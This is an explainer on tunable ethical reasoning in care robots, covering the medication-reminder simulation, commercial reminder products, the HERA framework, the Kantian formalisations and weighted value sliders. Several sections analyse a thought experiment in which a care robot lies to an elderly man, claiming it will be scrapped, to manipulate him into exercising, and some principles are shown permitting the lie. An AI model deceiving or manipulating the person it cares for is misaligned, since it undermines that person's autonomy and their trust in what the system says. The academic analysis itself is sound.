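# Adjustable and multi-principle ethics settings in assistive robots

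## What an ethics setting in a care robot is

Care robots help older and disabled people with daily life, in their own homes or in care homes. Some lift and carry, while others, known as social robots, talk, give reminders and keep watch. Even a robot that only gives reminders faces choices between things people value, often between a resident's autonomy and their health or safety. "Resident" here means whoever receives the care, at home or in an institution, and "autonomy" means that person's freedom to decide about their own life, not the robot's ability to work unsupervised. An ethics setting is a part of the robot's software that someone can adjust to change how the robot handles such choices.

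### The medication case

A robot reminds a resident to take a pill. The resident puts the reminder off once, then acknowledges it, but the robot's sensors show that the resident has not taken the pill. What should the robot do next?

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, built a computer simulation around this case, which goes back to the medical ethics of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and has many versions in machine ethics. Their robot has three options. It can report the missed dose at once to a care worker elsewhere, who can then step in. This favours the resident's wellbeing but bypasses the resident. It can log the event, which care workers will see when they next read the log, as they do several times a week, and reset its timer. This favours autonomy, but the resident misses a dose. Or it can remind the resident again, which promotes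 health but leaves the resident free to ignore the reminder.

Reminding the resident again is probably a sensible compromise for a round or two. But if the resident keeps acknowledging the reminders without taking the pill, the result is the same as with logging, except that the robot has also nagged the resident.

Logging a missed dose respects the resident's autonomy only if the resident meant to skip it, which Ramanayake and Nallur assume when they give logging a good score for autonomy. A resident who forgot made no decision for the robot to respect, and the simulated robot cannot tell whether a dose was forgotten or skipped on purpose.

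### What an ethical reasoner adds

Ordinary robot control gets the machine through its task. When a timer runs out, the robot speaks, checks a sensor for the pill, and restarts the timer. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that the robot phones the daughter if the pill is still there after fifteen minutes. That rule settles the medication case, perhaps without the programmer noticing that it makes a value judgement. Because the code doesn't explicitly represent autonomy or wellbeing, nobody can inspect or adjust the balance between them. The philosopher James Moor called machines like this implicit ethical agents, and used the term explicit ethical agents for machines that process morally relevant information as such.

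An ethical reasoner is software of the explicit sort. It represents ethical considerations openly and uses them to permit, forbid or rank the robot's actions. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation it forms a layer on top of the ordinary controls. For each action open to the robot, the layer does several things:

- It checks the action against two written rules. One forbids disobeying the resident's instructions. The other requires a report whenever a resident acknowledges a reminder and then does not take the medicine.
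- It estimates what the action would do to the resident's autonomy and wellbeing.
- It looks up how a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged similar situations.

The layer may then let the robot break a rule, but only if the practitioner's judgements support it and the robot's configured priorities allow it. When several actions remain, the resident's commands take priority. The software can also print an explanation that includes the rule the robot broke and the value this served.

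The drawback is that somebody has to express autonomy and wellbeing as numbers before a program can compare them, and those numbers are open to dispute. Still, a care home manager can challenge a number on a screen much more easily than a fifteen-minute timer set by someone who never thought of it as a moral choice.

### Principle, weight and threshold

People who talk of "adjusting a robot's ethics" may mean any of three different adjustments.

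One way to adjust a care robot's ethics is to change its ethical principle, the general rule by which the software judges actions. When a resident refuses a blood-pressure tablet, a robot that maximises total benefit will report the missed dose if the likely gain in health outweighs the resident's annoyance and loss of control. If the same robot instead treats residents' decisions about their own medicine as final, it will only log the missed dose, even if the likely health gain is larger. Some research software, such as the HERA framework, can judge the same action by several principles.

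Another way to adjust the setting is to keep the principle and change a value weight, a number that sets how much one value counts against another. In the simulation, two robots had the same high tolerance for risk, but one prioritized autonomy and the other wellbeing. The medicine was something like a painkiller, and the resident had missed no earlier doses. Both robots reminded the resident again. When the resident still didn't take the pill, the autonomy-leaning robot eventually logged the dose and reset its timer, while the wellbeing-leaning one reported it.

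The remaining adjustment is to the threshold at which the robot acts, which can be a number of minutes, a number of missed doses or a level of risk. Ramanayake and Nallur also compared two robots that both leaned towards autonomy but accepted different levels of risk. With the same painkiller, the more cautious robot never logged the missed dose, because doing so carried more risk than its threshold allowed, and it kept giving reminders instead. The researchers admit that this is not ideal. Two ethicists both gave the cautious robot three out of five, while one gave the bolder robot a four and the other gave it a five.

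The distinction between weights and thresholds is less clear in code than in theory. This program never adds up weighted values. A stronger preference for autonomy lowers the gain in autonomy needed to justify bending a rule, so the "weight" is a kind of threshold. Comparing two systems therefore requires checking what each slider changes inside the program, because its label may be misleading.

Some constraints, called fixed limits, hold whatever the ethics setting is. All four robots in the study, though tuned differently, reported the resident when the simulated medicine was one like insulin, where a missed dose can kill. This was not quite a fixed limit, because it came from the practitioner's stored judgements, which happened to agree with the reporting rule. Ramanayake and Nallur describe editing those judgements as a second way to tune the robot.

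### Who might hold the control

A designer can choose the balance before the robot leaves the factory. A provider, the organisation that supplies or runs the robot, can choose it for a whole building. Ramanayake and Nallur imagine two care homes that pick different profiles, one because it wants its robots to promote autonomy actively and the other because it wants this only where the risk is minimal. The resident can also choose, or a relative can do so through a phone app. A clinician has a claim too, because how much a missed dose matters is a medical question. If a person cannot decide and the others disagree, a court may have to, though the law on who has authority varies by place.

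Control can be divided among several of these people, as it already is in ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fixes the robot's character, including things it will never say or do even if the user asks. A family caregiver can suggest a goal, but the robot promotes it only once the user has agreed. If the user connects the robot to health professionals, those professionals set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, one of them as its chief executive, so this is partly the maker's own account of its intentions.

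Residents are the obvious people to set the balance, perhaps through a value profile (a record of how a person ranks or weighs values), but dementia makes this hard. Decision-making capacity, the ability to make a decision oneself, is specific to a decision and a time. A person may be able to choose when to be reminded to drink water but unable to weigh the risk of skipping insulin, or may manage both in the morning and neither by evening. ElliQ's approval step protects only users who understand what they are approving, and Intuition Robotics built the robot for people who live alone, not for dementia care.

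An untaken pill is also harder to interpret. The resident may be refusing it, may have forgotten it, or may wrongly believe they have already taken it. Logging the missed dose respects a refusal but comes close to neglect in the other two cases. A setting that the resident chose two years ago, before the diagnosis, may be the best evidence of what they want, or it may be out of date, and they may no longer be able to say which. At that point a surrogate, someone who decides on behalf of a person who lacks capacity for the decision, has to take over. Surrogates are often relatives, who have their own worries and want reassurance.

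There is little official guidance. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* and noted that nobody had developed relevant standards for using social robots in care settings. They classed conflicts between residents, carers and society as "unsettled questions". Their literature search dates from early 2023, so the review doesn't cover later work.

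### What is on sale in late 2026

Several care robots on the market let someone adjust reminders and alerts through schedules, contact lists and notification rules. Strictly speaking, these are not ethics settings, because no ethical reasoner uses them. The makers do not advertise a choice of ethical principle or a control that trades autonomy against safety. But the schedules, lists and rules have much the same effect as a threshold, and whoever fills them in decides how the robot handles the medication case.

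*Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ElliQ has been on general sale since 2022, for a $250 fee and a subscription that starts at $40 a month. Relatives can use Intuition Robotics' phone app, *ElliQ Connect*, to suggest medication reminders, which the resident must approve, and can then track whether the resident follows them. The Robot Report's article on a package for caregivers describes relatives setting care goals and receiving alerts about significant changes in health or behaviour, but does not mention the resident's agreement, which Berlinger and colleagues stress. Residents can also negotiate the robot's insistence informally, as with one 88-year-old owner who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he sometimes has to tell the robot to leave him alone for a while.

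In Britain the provider has more control. The home-care company Cera bought the GenieConnect robot platform in November 2025 (Digital Health, *Cera acquires robotics platform and scales home care robots*, 2025), and nearly 1,000 people now have one of the robots (The Independent, *If it tells me to walk, I get my stick*). The robot asks people whether they have taken their medication and alerts the care team if they stop responding. Service Robotics, which developed the platform, says in a government supplier listing that the person who lives with the robot cannot open the care portal. That person decides which relatives and friends may join a private contact group, and Service Robotics' *GenieConnect* app lets those contacts schedule reminders. The person therefore approves who can set reminders, rather than approving each reminder as an ElliQ user does.

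Tessa, a small Dutch robot intended for people with early to moderate dementia, goes further by letting both professional and family carers program what it says, according to the design thesis *Adapting care robot Tessa for early-stage dementia with implementation through general practitioners*. It comes with example scripts that the caregiver rewrites through an app. In *Meet Tessa the little robot helper*, van de Wouw put the number in use at 1,500. Mylo, a home robot that was in market trials in 2021, worked similarly. Lafleur, its maker's founder, said that a "primary contact" schedules every prompt. She also said that Mylo never stops its user from leaving the house, which is close to a fixed limit. It gives a polite spoken prompt and then, if necessary, notifies the contact. Four products are too few to support a firm generalisation, but the one that gives the resident the most say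 is also the one its makers did not design for people with dementia.

The nearest commercial match to the medication case is GrandCare's touch-screen system for the home, which is not a robot. According to GrandCare's *Medication Reminders* help page, a resident who asks for a later reminder gets one after fifteen minutes, and a resident who refuses gets no more reminders until the next medicine is due. Caregivers may still find out about a refusal, because they set their own rules for whether the system notifies them when the resident has not reported taking a dose. The Hero pill dispenser has a similar control for doses more than fifteen minutes late. According to Hero's *How do I set up phone reminders*, the account's administrator, who may be the user or a caregiver, chooses a phone call, a text message or neither.

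Health services that run medication dispensers tend to have missed-dose alerts sent to their own staff. North Iceland Healthcare Institution's *Medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value* (2026) reports 75 Evondos machines in clients' homes, which notify staff whenever someone does not take a dose. The machine also locks the missed dose away, according to Parkinson's UK. The Icelandic service reports adherence above 99.5%, but this figure counts doses taken and cannot show whether anyone would have preferred to refuse one. After an alert, people decide what to do under their service's procedures. In London, Camden Council's *Pill dispenser incidents & medications* has staff check that the contact centre has tried to persuade the person to take the pills, and provides for calls to next of kin or a carer.

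More capable machines are still in research. The University of New Hampshire is testing a dementia-care robot in people's homes with a $2.8 million federal grant. Sensors around the house trigger reminders or alerts, and the robot checks that the person has done what it prompted. One of these robots, a wheeled Stretch 4, works in the home of a man with dementia and his partner. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* that it follows a care routine pinned to the wall and plays no part in deciding doses. The hardware's list price is $29,950, but individuals cannot yet buy it for home use. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) describes another trial, for people with cognitive impairment, and the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) is recruiting older adults to live with ElliQ.

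Adjustable ethical reasoners are further from being sold than any of these. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot exists only as software that interacts with a simulated resident, and they say they do not intend it for real-world use.

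## Judging one action by several ethical principles: the HERA framework

Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot balances two values inside a single scheme, whereas HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) holds several ethical principles and applies each one separately to the same action. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA as a software library for robot builders. Its authors run the library on a talking laboratory robot called IMMANUEL. The cases in the paper are thought experiments, including one about a care robot that lies to an old man for the sake of his health.

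### Describing the situation

HERA cannot judge anything until someone has described the situation in a fixed format, the causal agency model. It has six parts:

- the actions the robot could take (A)
- the consequences that might follow (C)
- a structural equation for each consequence, which states what would make it true (F)
- the intentions behind each action (I), meaning the action itself and whichever of its consequences the robot is aiming at
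- a utility for every action and consequence (u), a whole number that is positive for good things and negative for bad ones
- the options (W), each of which picks exactly one action

Every action and consequence is either true or false. The equation c2 := c1 means that the second consequence occurs exactly when the first does, and c2 := ¬a1 means that it occurs when the robot does not take action a1. The equations cannot be circular, so the software can work out the consequences level by level, starting with those that depend only on the action. This excludes feedback loops, which are common in everyday life. For example, if exercise lifts someone's mood and the better mood leads them to exercise again, the modeller must split the loop into separate days.

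HERA gives doing nothing its own action variable. This variable never appears in an equation, so refraining can allow harm but cannot cause it. A modeller who thinks a care robot's silence about a missed dose is itself harmful has to model the silence as an ordinary action.

Some principles depend on what the robot caused, which HERA determines with the but-for test. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first. To check this, the software sets the first to false, overriding its equation, and works out the consequences again. The test is simple but sometimes gives odd answers. In another of the paper's cases, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. That person would have drowned anyway, so by the but-for test the crew do not cause the death.

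### Three principles

The utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of everything that holds in an option, including the absence of things that might have happened. It permits an option only if no alternative has a higher total, regardless of the robot's intentions or methods.

The Pareto principle compares options without adding up their consequences. One option dominates another if it has all the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. The principle forbids only dominated options, so if there are two options and each is better than the other in some respect, it permits both.

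The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, also takes account of intentions and causes. It permits an action only if five conditions hold:

1. The action itself is good or neutral: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The robot intends no bad consequence.
3. The robot intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero.

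The fourth condition separates harm that is a side effect, which the principle can accept, from harm that the robot uses as a tool.

### The lie to Mr Smith

Mr Smith lives at home with a care robot whose task is to get him to exercise and eat healthily. He is very unmotivated. The robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is untrue, but it gets Mr Smith to do his daily exercises.

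Lindner and colleagues give the robot two actions, lying (a1) and refraining from lying (a2). The rest is a chain:

- c1 := a1. The lie gives Mr Smith a false belief, with a utility of −1.
- c2 := c1. The false belief motivates him.
- c3 := c2. Because he is motivated, he exercises regularly.
- c4 := c3. Because he exercises, he is healthy, with a utility of +5. Being unhealthy has a utility of −5.

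In lying, the robot intends the lie and Mr Smith's health, so I(a1) = {a1, c4}. The principles then disagree:

| Principle | Lying | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | "Not applicable" in the paper's table, permissible in its text |

Under the utilitarian principle, lying scores −1 + 5 = 4. Refraining scores −5, or −4 if the modeller also awards a point for Mr Smith not being deceived. The principle forbids refraining, so the robot must lie.

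Lying makes him healthy but gives him a false belief, and not lying does neither. Neither option dominates the other, so the Pareto principle permits both and doesn't help the robot choose.

The principle of double effect forbids the lie. Four of its five conditions hold, because lying is neutral in itself here, the robot intends only something good, and the total is positive. The fourth condition fails because a bad consequence, Mr Smith's false belief, is the means to a good one. If he had not believed the lie, he would not have exercised and would not be healthy. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can put the −1 on the action instead of on the false belief, and the lie then fails the first condition.

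It is less clear how double effect should treat refraining. Lindner and colleagues first say that the principle makes no sense for an action with no direct consequences, which matches the "N/A" in their table. Later they call refraining permissible because it causes nothing. Their formal definition, however, seems to forbid it, because the third condition requires an intended good consequence and a robot that merely refrains has none. Readers can see what the researchers meant, but a program that followed the definition literally would forbid both lying and not lying, leaving Mr Smith's robot with no permitted option.

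The verdicts also depend on which actions the model includes. If the modeller adds honest encouragement as a third action and assumes that it works, the utilitarian principle forbids the lie, because honesty scores 5 and lying scores 4. The Pareto principle also forbids the lie, because honest encouragement dominates it. Lindner and colleagues avoid this result by making Mr Smith so hard to motivate that honest encouragement would fail.

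The model also leaves out Mr Smith's autonomy. He would rather not exercise, but the robot loses no points for lying to get him to do it. Suppose the modeller adds a consequence, "Mr Smith decides for himself", which is true only if the robot does not lie, and gives it as much weight as his health (+5 if true and −5 if false). Lying now scores −1 and refraining scores at least 0, so the utilitarian verdict flips. The utility of that consequence acts as a value weight, so whoever sets it decides how much Mr Smith's autonomy counts.

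### Using a person merely as a means

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added a principle that needs no utilities. Kant's rule is that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. To express this rule, they list the people who count morally, record whom each action and consequence affects for better or worse, and specify each action's goals.

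An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them. Lindner and Bentzen define treating someone as a means in two ways and let the modeller choose between them. Under the narrower definition, an action treats a person as a means if something it brings about affects them and also helps to cause the goal. Under the wider one, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects them. The principle permits an action if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

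In the most telling example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everyone gains, and the utilitarian and double-effect principles permit the gift. The Kantian principle forbids it because Bob uses Alice's happiness to please Celia without caring about it for its own sake. If Alice's happiness is also one of his goals, the principle permits the gift. This requirement is demanding, since a taxi passenger would have to count the driver's earnings among the goals of the ride. The principle also forbids borrowing $100 with no intention of repaying it, because the borrower's goal harms the lender.

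Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss Mr Smith, but their definitions settle his case. The false belief affects him and helps bring about the robot's goal, so the robot treats him as a means. That goal, his own health, benefits him, so the robot also treats him as an end, and the principle permits the lie. Kant condemned even kind lies, but Lindner and Bentzen say they are not trying to interpret him correctly. Their principle would forbid the same lie if the robot's only goal were to improve a care home's activity figures. It does not protect Mr Smith from deception for his own good, which is the more likely temptation in care.

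The basic principle permits letting someone drown, because doing so does not use them as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add that an agent should choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This addition makes matters worse for Mr Smith. Lying has a goal that benefits him and refraining has none, so under this rule the robot ought to lie.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which formalises a different part of Kant's theory, objects that Lindner and Bentzen's approach relies on an informal and subjective notion of who is "affected". The objection is fair, because the results depend on the plus and minus signs in the model, which the modeller supplies.

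### When the robot does not know what people value

The 2017 version of HERA also handles uncertainty about utilities. The robot holds several causal agency models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule when it observes people praising or condemning something. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd example in which a robot is uncertain whether it is good to bake three people a cake or to kill them.

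The four models are that cake and death are both bad, that only cake is good, that only death is good, and that both are good. Each starts with a probability of 0.25. The stakes are 1 for the cake and 3 for the deaths. The calculation assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and anything else with probability 0.2, and that they condemn a good thing with probability 0.2 and anything else with probability 0.8. After the robot observes someone praising a cake, the probabilities of the four models, in the same order, become 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40. After it then observes someone condemning a death, they become 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16.

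To get from there to a moral judgement, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the models in which a principle permits the action. Lindner and colleagues call the result the belief in permissibility. Each cell gives it at the start, after the praise and after the condemnation:

| Principle | Baking a cake | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
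| Pareto | 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.36 |

Praise for the cake does not change the utilitarian figures. Three deaths outweigh a cake whether death is good or bad, so a utilitarian robot must learn which it is before it can tell whether to bake. After both observations, all three principles favour baking. The Pareto figure for killing stays higher than those for the other two principles because the Pareto principle permits both actions when each brings a different harm.

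The same method works for Mr Smith. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to false beliefs being bad and being neutral, a scolding for deceiving him raises the probability that they are bad to 0.8. Under double effect, the probability that lying is permissible then drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Under the utilitarian principle it stays at 1, because the health benefit outweighs any harm from the false belief in both models.

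This is a small step towards a robot that learns what people care about, but it has an obvious gap for home care because the update rule ignores who is giving the praise. If a daughter praises the robot for getting her father to exercise and the father condemns it, the two observations count equally, although it is his life. The robot also learns only which of the listed models is more likely, so it cannot discover a utility that nobody included. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions for later work.

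### Giving reasons for a verdict

A verdict of "forbidden" is of little use to a resident or a care worker without the reasons for it. Lindner and Möllney (2019) showed in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* how HERA can derive those reasons from the same logical formula that produced the verdict.

The do-no-harm principle, also in the library, forbids any action that causes something bad, so it forbids the lie to Mr Smith. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Here, those facts are that the false belief is bad and that the lie causes it. A necessary reason is a fact without which the verdict would have been different. Both facts are necessary reasons, because the principle would permit the lie if the false belief were not bad or if the lie did not cause it. HERA gives priority to necessary reasons that are also part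 of a sufficient one because they make short explanations, such as "the lie is impermissible because it causes a false belief."

Sometimes no such reason exists. If the lie also caused Mr Smith distress, either harm would be enough to forbid it, so removing only one would not change the verdict. HERA must then use the longer kinds of reason. Producing an explanation can also take too long for a resident who asks why the robot has phoned the nurse. Explaining a double-effect verdict took several minutes on a desktop computer, even for a simple case with one person on each of two railway tracks.

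Lindner and Möllney raise a deeper doubt, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Stocker. Someone who visits a friend in hospital should explain the visit by saying that they care about the friend, not that visiting "does not cause harm". A care robot that cited the do-no-harm principle to justify keeping someone company would be giving an accurate but rather chilling explanation.

People seem to learn something about a robot's principles from explanations of this kind. For *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each person read a robot's verdict on whether a man may pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, along with a reason based on one of three principles. They then predicted what the robot would say about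 pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. In both the utilitarian and deontological versions, the robot permitted pulling the lever, in the first because five lives are better than one and in the second because pulling a lever is not inherently bad. Yet people who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot much more likely to approve of the push than those who had read the deontological one. Since the verdict was the same, the difference must have come from the reason.

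The researchers also expected that mentioning the alternative ("he could refrain, but...") would help, but it made no significant difference. These findings come from only one pair of famous dilemmas, and the participants, whose average age was 27, were not care home residents.

### Three arguments for several principles, and how they hold up

Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for building more than one principle into a robot. One is that more people might accept an action if several principles permit it. That is plausible, but the paper's own boat case counts against it. All three principles permit the crew to throw the biggest person into the sea, which probably doesn't settle the matter for most people. Double effect permits it only because of the quirk in the but-for test. All the principles also use the same model, so an omission in the model can make them all give the wrong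 answer. If the model leaves out Mr Smith's autonomy, none of the principles will take it into account, even if they all agree.

Another is that when principles disagree, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. Some evidence suggests that disagreement is a useful signal. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) used causal agency models to study which dilemmas people find hard. According to Lindner and colleagues, the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as difficult. These results are preliminary, according to the paper's subtitle.

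Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) tested this kind of conversation in *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, where people discussed with the robot IMMANUEL whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. When IMMANUEL talks about a dilemma, it plays stored gestures and sentence patterns so that it appears to think before giving a verdict. In the study, it first said it was uncertain, then disagreed with whatever view the person held, and finally asked for a justification. Participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgements began more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontological (duty-based) ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. Both groups included people who argued for lying and people who argued against it.

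That makes IMMANUEL look like a decent discussion partner, but it is not evidence that HERA's verdicts are good, because the robot took the opposite side each time. The range of arguments is also a problem for HERA, since a person's general leaning did not determine which side they took on the lie. *Discussions about lying with an ethical reasoning robot* concludes that social robots need more fine-grained representations of moral reasons.

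People may blame a robot more if it expresses uncertainty. In a pilot study, Stellmach and Lindner (2018), *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 people a video of a robot that explained a dilemma and its decision, with or without expressing doubt. Doubt had no significant effect on people's impression of the robot. A follow-up with the same title reported two experiments, which found that people who did not already know the dilemma blamed the robot more when it expressed doubt, apparently because it seemed more humanlike. Most residents will not know the dilemma either. Hesitating can also be unsafe. A robot that stops to consult people about an untaken insulin dose has in effect chosen to delay, and if the resident has dementia, it also needs to know whom to ask.

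The remaining reason, that different principles can give robots different personalities, comes closest to an ethics setting. Mr Smith could choose a double-effect robot if he wants never to be manipulated, or a utilitarian one if he would rather be tricked for the sake of his health. But a choice between principles is too coarse for someone who would forgive a white lie about exercise but not one about medicine. They would need to edit the model's utilities or causal chain.

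### Who writes the model

HERA presents the verdicts side by side but does not choose between them. The utilitarian principle permits the robot's action towards Mr Smith and the double-effect principle forbids it, so a rule for deciding which verdict the robot should follow would have to come from outside the framework.

Someone also has to build the model by hand, which Lindner and colleagues list among HERA's limitations. Lindner and Möllney use the runaway trolley to show how much this matters. Many textbooks say that deontology, which judges the action itself, forbids pulling the lever. HERA's deontological principle permits it because pulling a lever counts as neutral in the model. To get the textbook answer, the modeller keeps the same principle but gives the action a negative utility, on the view that pulling the lever and killing the person are the same act. In a care home, someone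 would likewise have to decide whether switching on a bedroom sensor is a neutral act or an intrusion.

Language models may take over some of the drafting of ethical rules. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns general principles into specific rules, which a person then reviews, edits and ranks before the software makes a plan. The reviewer needs to understand a formal planning language, which few residents or care home managers do, and the paper leaves that problem to future work.

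### A modular alternative

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) addressed the same problem in the same year in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. They criticized many earlier systems for simply telling the program which actions are wrong, which leaves the moral reasoning to the programmer. Their framework, written in a logic-programming language, has four modules. The first simulates what happens, the second traces what caused what, the third defines what is good, and the fourth defines what is right, using eight principles that range from act utilitarianism to a ban on killing.

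The main difference from HERA is in the module for the good. HERA takes the utility of each consequence as an input, whereas Berreby and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the number of people affected, a weight for the group they belong to and a weight for the value or right at stake. This makes the value weight visible as a separate number. They mention that the weights might depend on the person, with autonomy mattering more for adults and safety mattering more for children.

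The test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments, each given to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, while Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from those who died. If the good consists in being helpful, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which saves a net 20 lives. If the theory of the good changes to respecting the right to life, the same principle permits only Alpha. Patients whose condition stays the same now count as good outcomes because nobody has violated their right to life, so by the framework's arithmetic Alpha scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. Double effect forbids Gamma under both theories because the deaths are the means to the cures.

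The two frameworks also differ on Kant. Berreby and colleagues forbid any action with an effect that involves people but is not itself the aim of the action. Under that rule the lie to Mr Smith is wrong, because his false belief involves him and is not the robot's aim. Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits the lie. A resident would therefore learn very little from a "Kantian" option on a settings menu unless it came with the formula. Both frameworks stop at assessing actions, and Berreby and colleagues say that they leave open what the agent does with the result. A later paper in the same line, *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), concentrates on the causal part.

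### HERA since 2017

HERA has developed mainly by extending its checks from single actions to plans. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes how Lindner and others check a whole sequence of actions against the formula for each principle. Krarup and colleagues built on this with a system that answers questions of the form "why A rather than B?". It makes a new plan that includes B, checks both plans against the principle the user names, and reports how they differ morally. The user can then ask again with another principle. Judging plans is more realistic for care than judging single actions, since looking after someone like Mr Smith takes many small steps.

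The library is also used in teaching. In the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, students run it in Python, with the flowers case as a worked example, and then model the false promise and a case of suicide themselves. The session's list of principles includes three deontological principles, the utilitarian principle, double effect, do no harm and "do no instrumental harm", but not the Pareto principle.

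A more basic limitation is that HERA models do not include probabilities. In the model for Mr Smith's robot, it is certain that the lie will work, that he will exercise and that he will be healthy. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that the plan-checking methods of Lindner's group assume such certainty, and propose a planner that combines several moral theories with probabilities. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take his neighbour's. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, and so a 16% chance of surviving the two hours until his next delivery. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, but his neighbour may die without it. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the people who must approve the system before anyone uses it, whether owners, regulators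 or those it affects, and they expect these people to disagree.

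## From conflicting principles to a single action

When a robot notices an untaken pill, its software may produce several verdicts or scores, but the robot can do only one thing next. The rule that turns them into one action often gets little thought. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that the programmer often chooses between a robot's possible plans, and may do so by the order in which the plans appear in a file.

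To compare the rules, suppose the robot in the medication case scores its three options on each value from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). The scores are illustrative.

| Action | Autonomy | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Report the missed dose to a care worker | −1 | +1 |
| Remind the resident again | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log the missed dose | +1 | −1 |

### Vetoes and priority orders

A veto removes some actions before the robot compares the rest. If the robot may not tell anyone about a missed dose without the resident's consent, the veto rules out reporting it. If the robot then ranks the remaining actions by wellbeing, it will remind the resident again. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) mentions a HERA-based system of this kind, which uses utilitarianism to choose among actions that are equally acceptable under another theory.

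Someone has to write the vetoes, choose a measure to rank the remaining options, and decide what happens if none remain. Vetoes are hard to write because the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Even a reminder carries a small risk, since the resident could fall on the way to the pill box, so a veto on any chance of harm would leave the robot with no permitted action. The usual fix is to veto an action only when the probability of harm exceeds a limit. Nobody agrees where to set that limit, and Kolker and colleagues warn that if the limit depends on how much good the action might do, the veto soon becomes an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

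A strict priority order puts one value first and uses the next only to break ties. The robot reports if wellbeing comes first and logs if autonomy does. It never chooses to remind the resident again, because that option does not score highest on either value. The order is the only setting, which makes it easy to explain to a resident, but the results are harsh. If reminding scored 0.99 for wellbeing, a robot that put wellbeing first would still report, however much the resident minded.

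### One control, three behaviours

A weighted sum lets a large gain in one value make up for a small loss in another. Let w be the value weight for autonomy, between 0 and 1, and give wellbeing whatever is left:

score = w × autonomy + (1 − w) × wellbeing

With the scores in the table, this gives:

- Report: 1 − 2w
- Remind again: 0.2 + 0.1w
- Log: 2w − 1

The robot takes the action with the highest score. Reporting and reminding tie when 1 − 2w = 0.2 + 0.1w, at w ≈ 0.38. Reminding and logging tie when 0.2 + 0.1w = 2w − 1, at w ≈ 0.63. So the robot reports when w is below about 0.38, reminds again when w is between about 0.38 and 0.63, and logs when w is higher.

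A slider varies w continuously, but the robot has only three behaviours. A resident who moves it from 0.40 to 0.60 will notice no difference in this situation, but moving it from 0.39 to 0.37 means a care worker will hear about the missed dose. The resident can't tell this from the slider unless the software also shows what the robot would do at each setting.

### A compromise that no weight selects

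Now suppose that reminding again scores −0.1 on both autonomy and wellbeing, meaning it does slightly more harm than good to each. This could easily happen after several reminders, when the resident is annoyed and still has not taken the pill. Reminding again is still a compromise, because reporting is much worse for autonomy and logging is much worse for wellbeing.

Yet no weight selects this action, because it always scores −0.1, while reporting scores at least 0 when w is 0.5 or less and logging scores at least 0 when w is 0.5 or more. The slider therefore produces only two behaviours, with an abrupt switch from reporting to logging at the midpoint.

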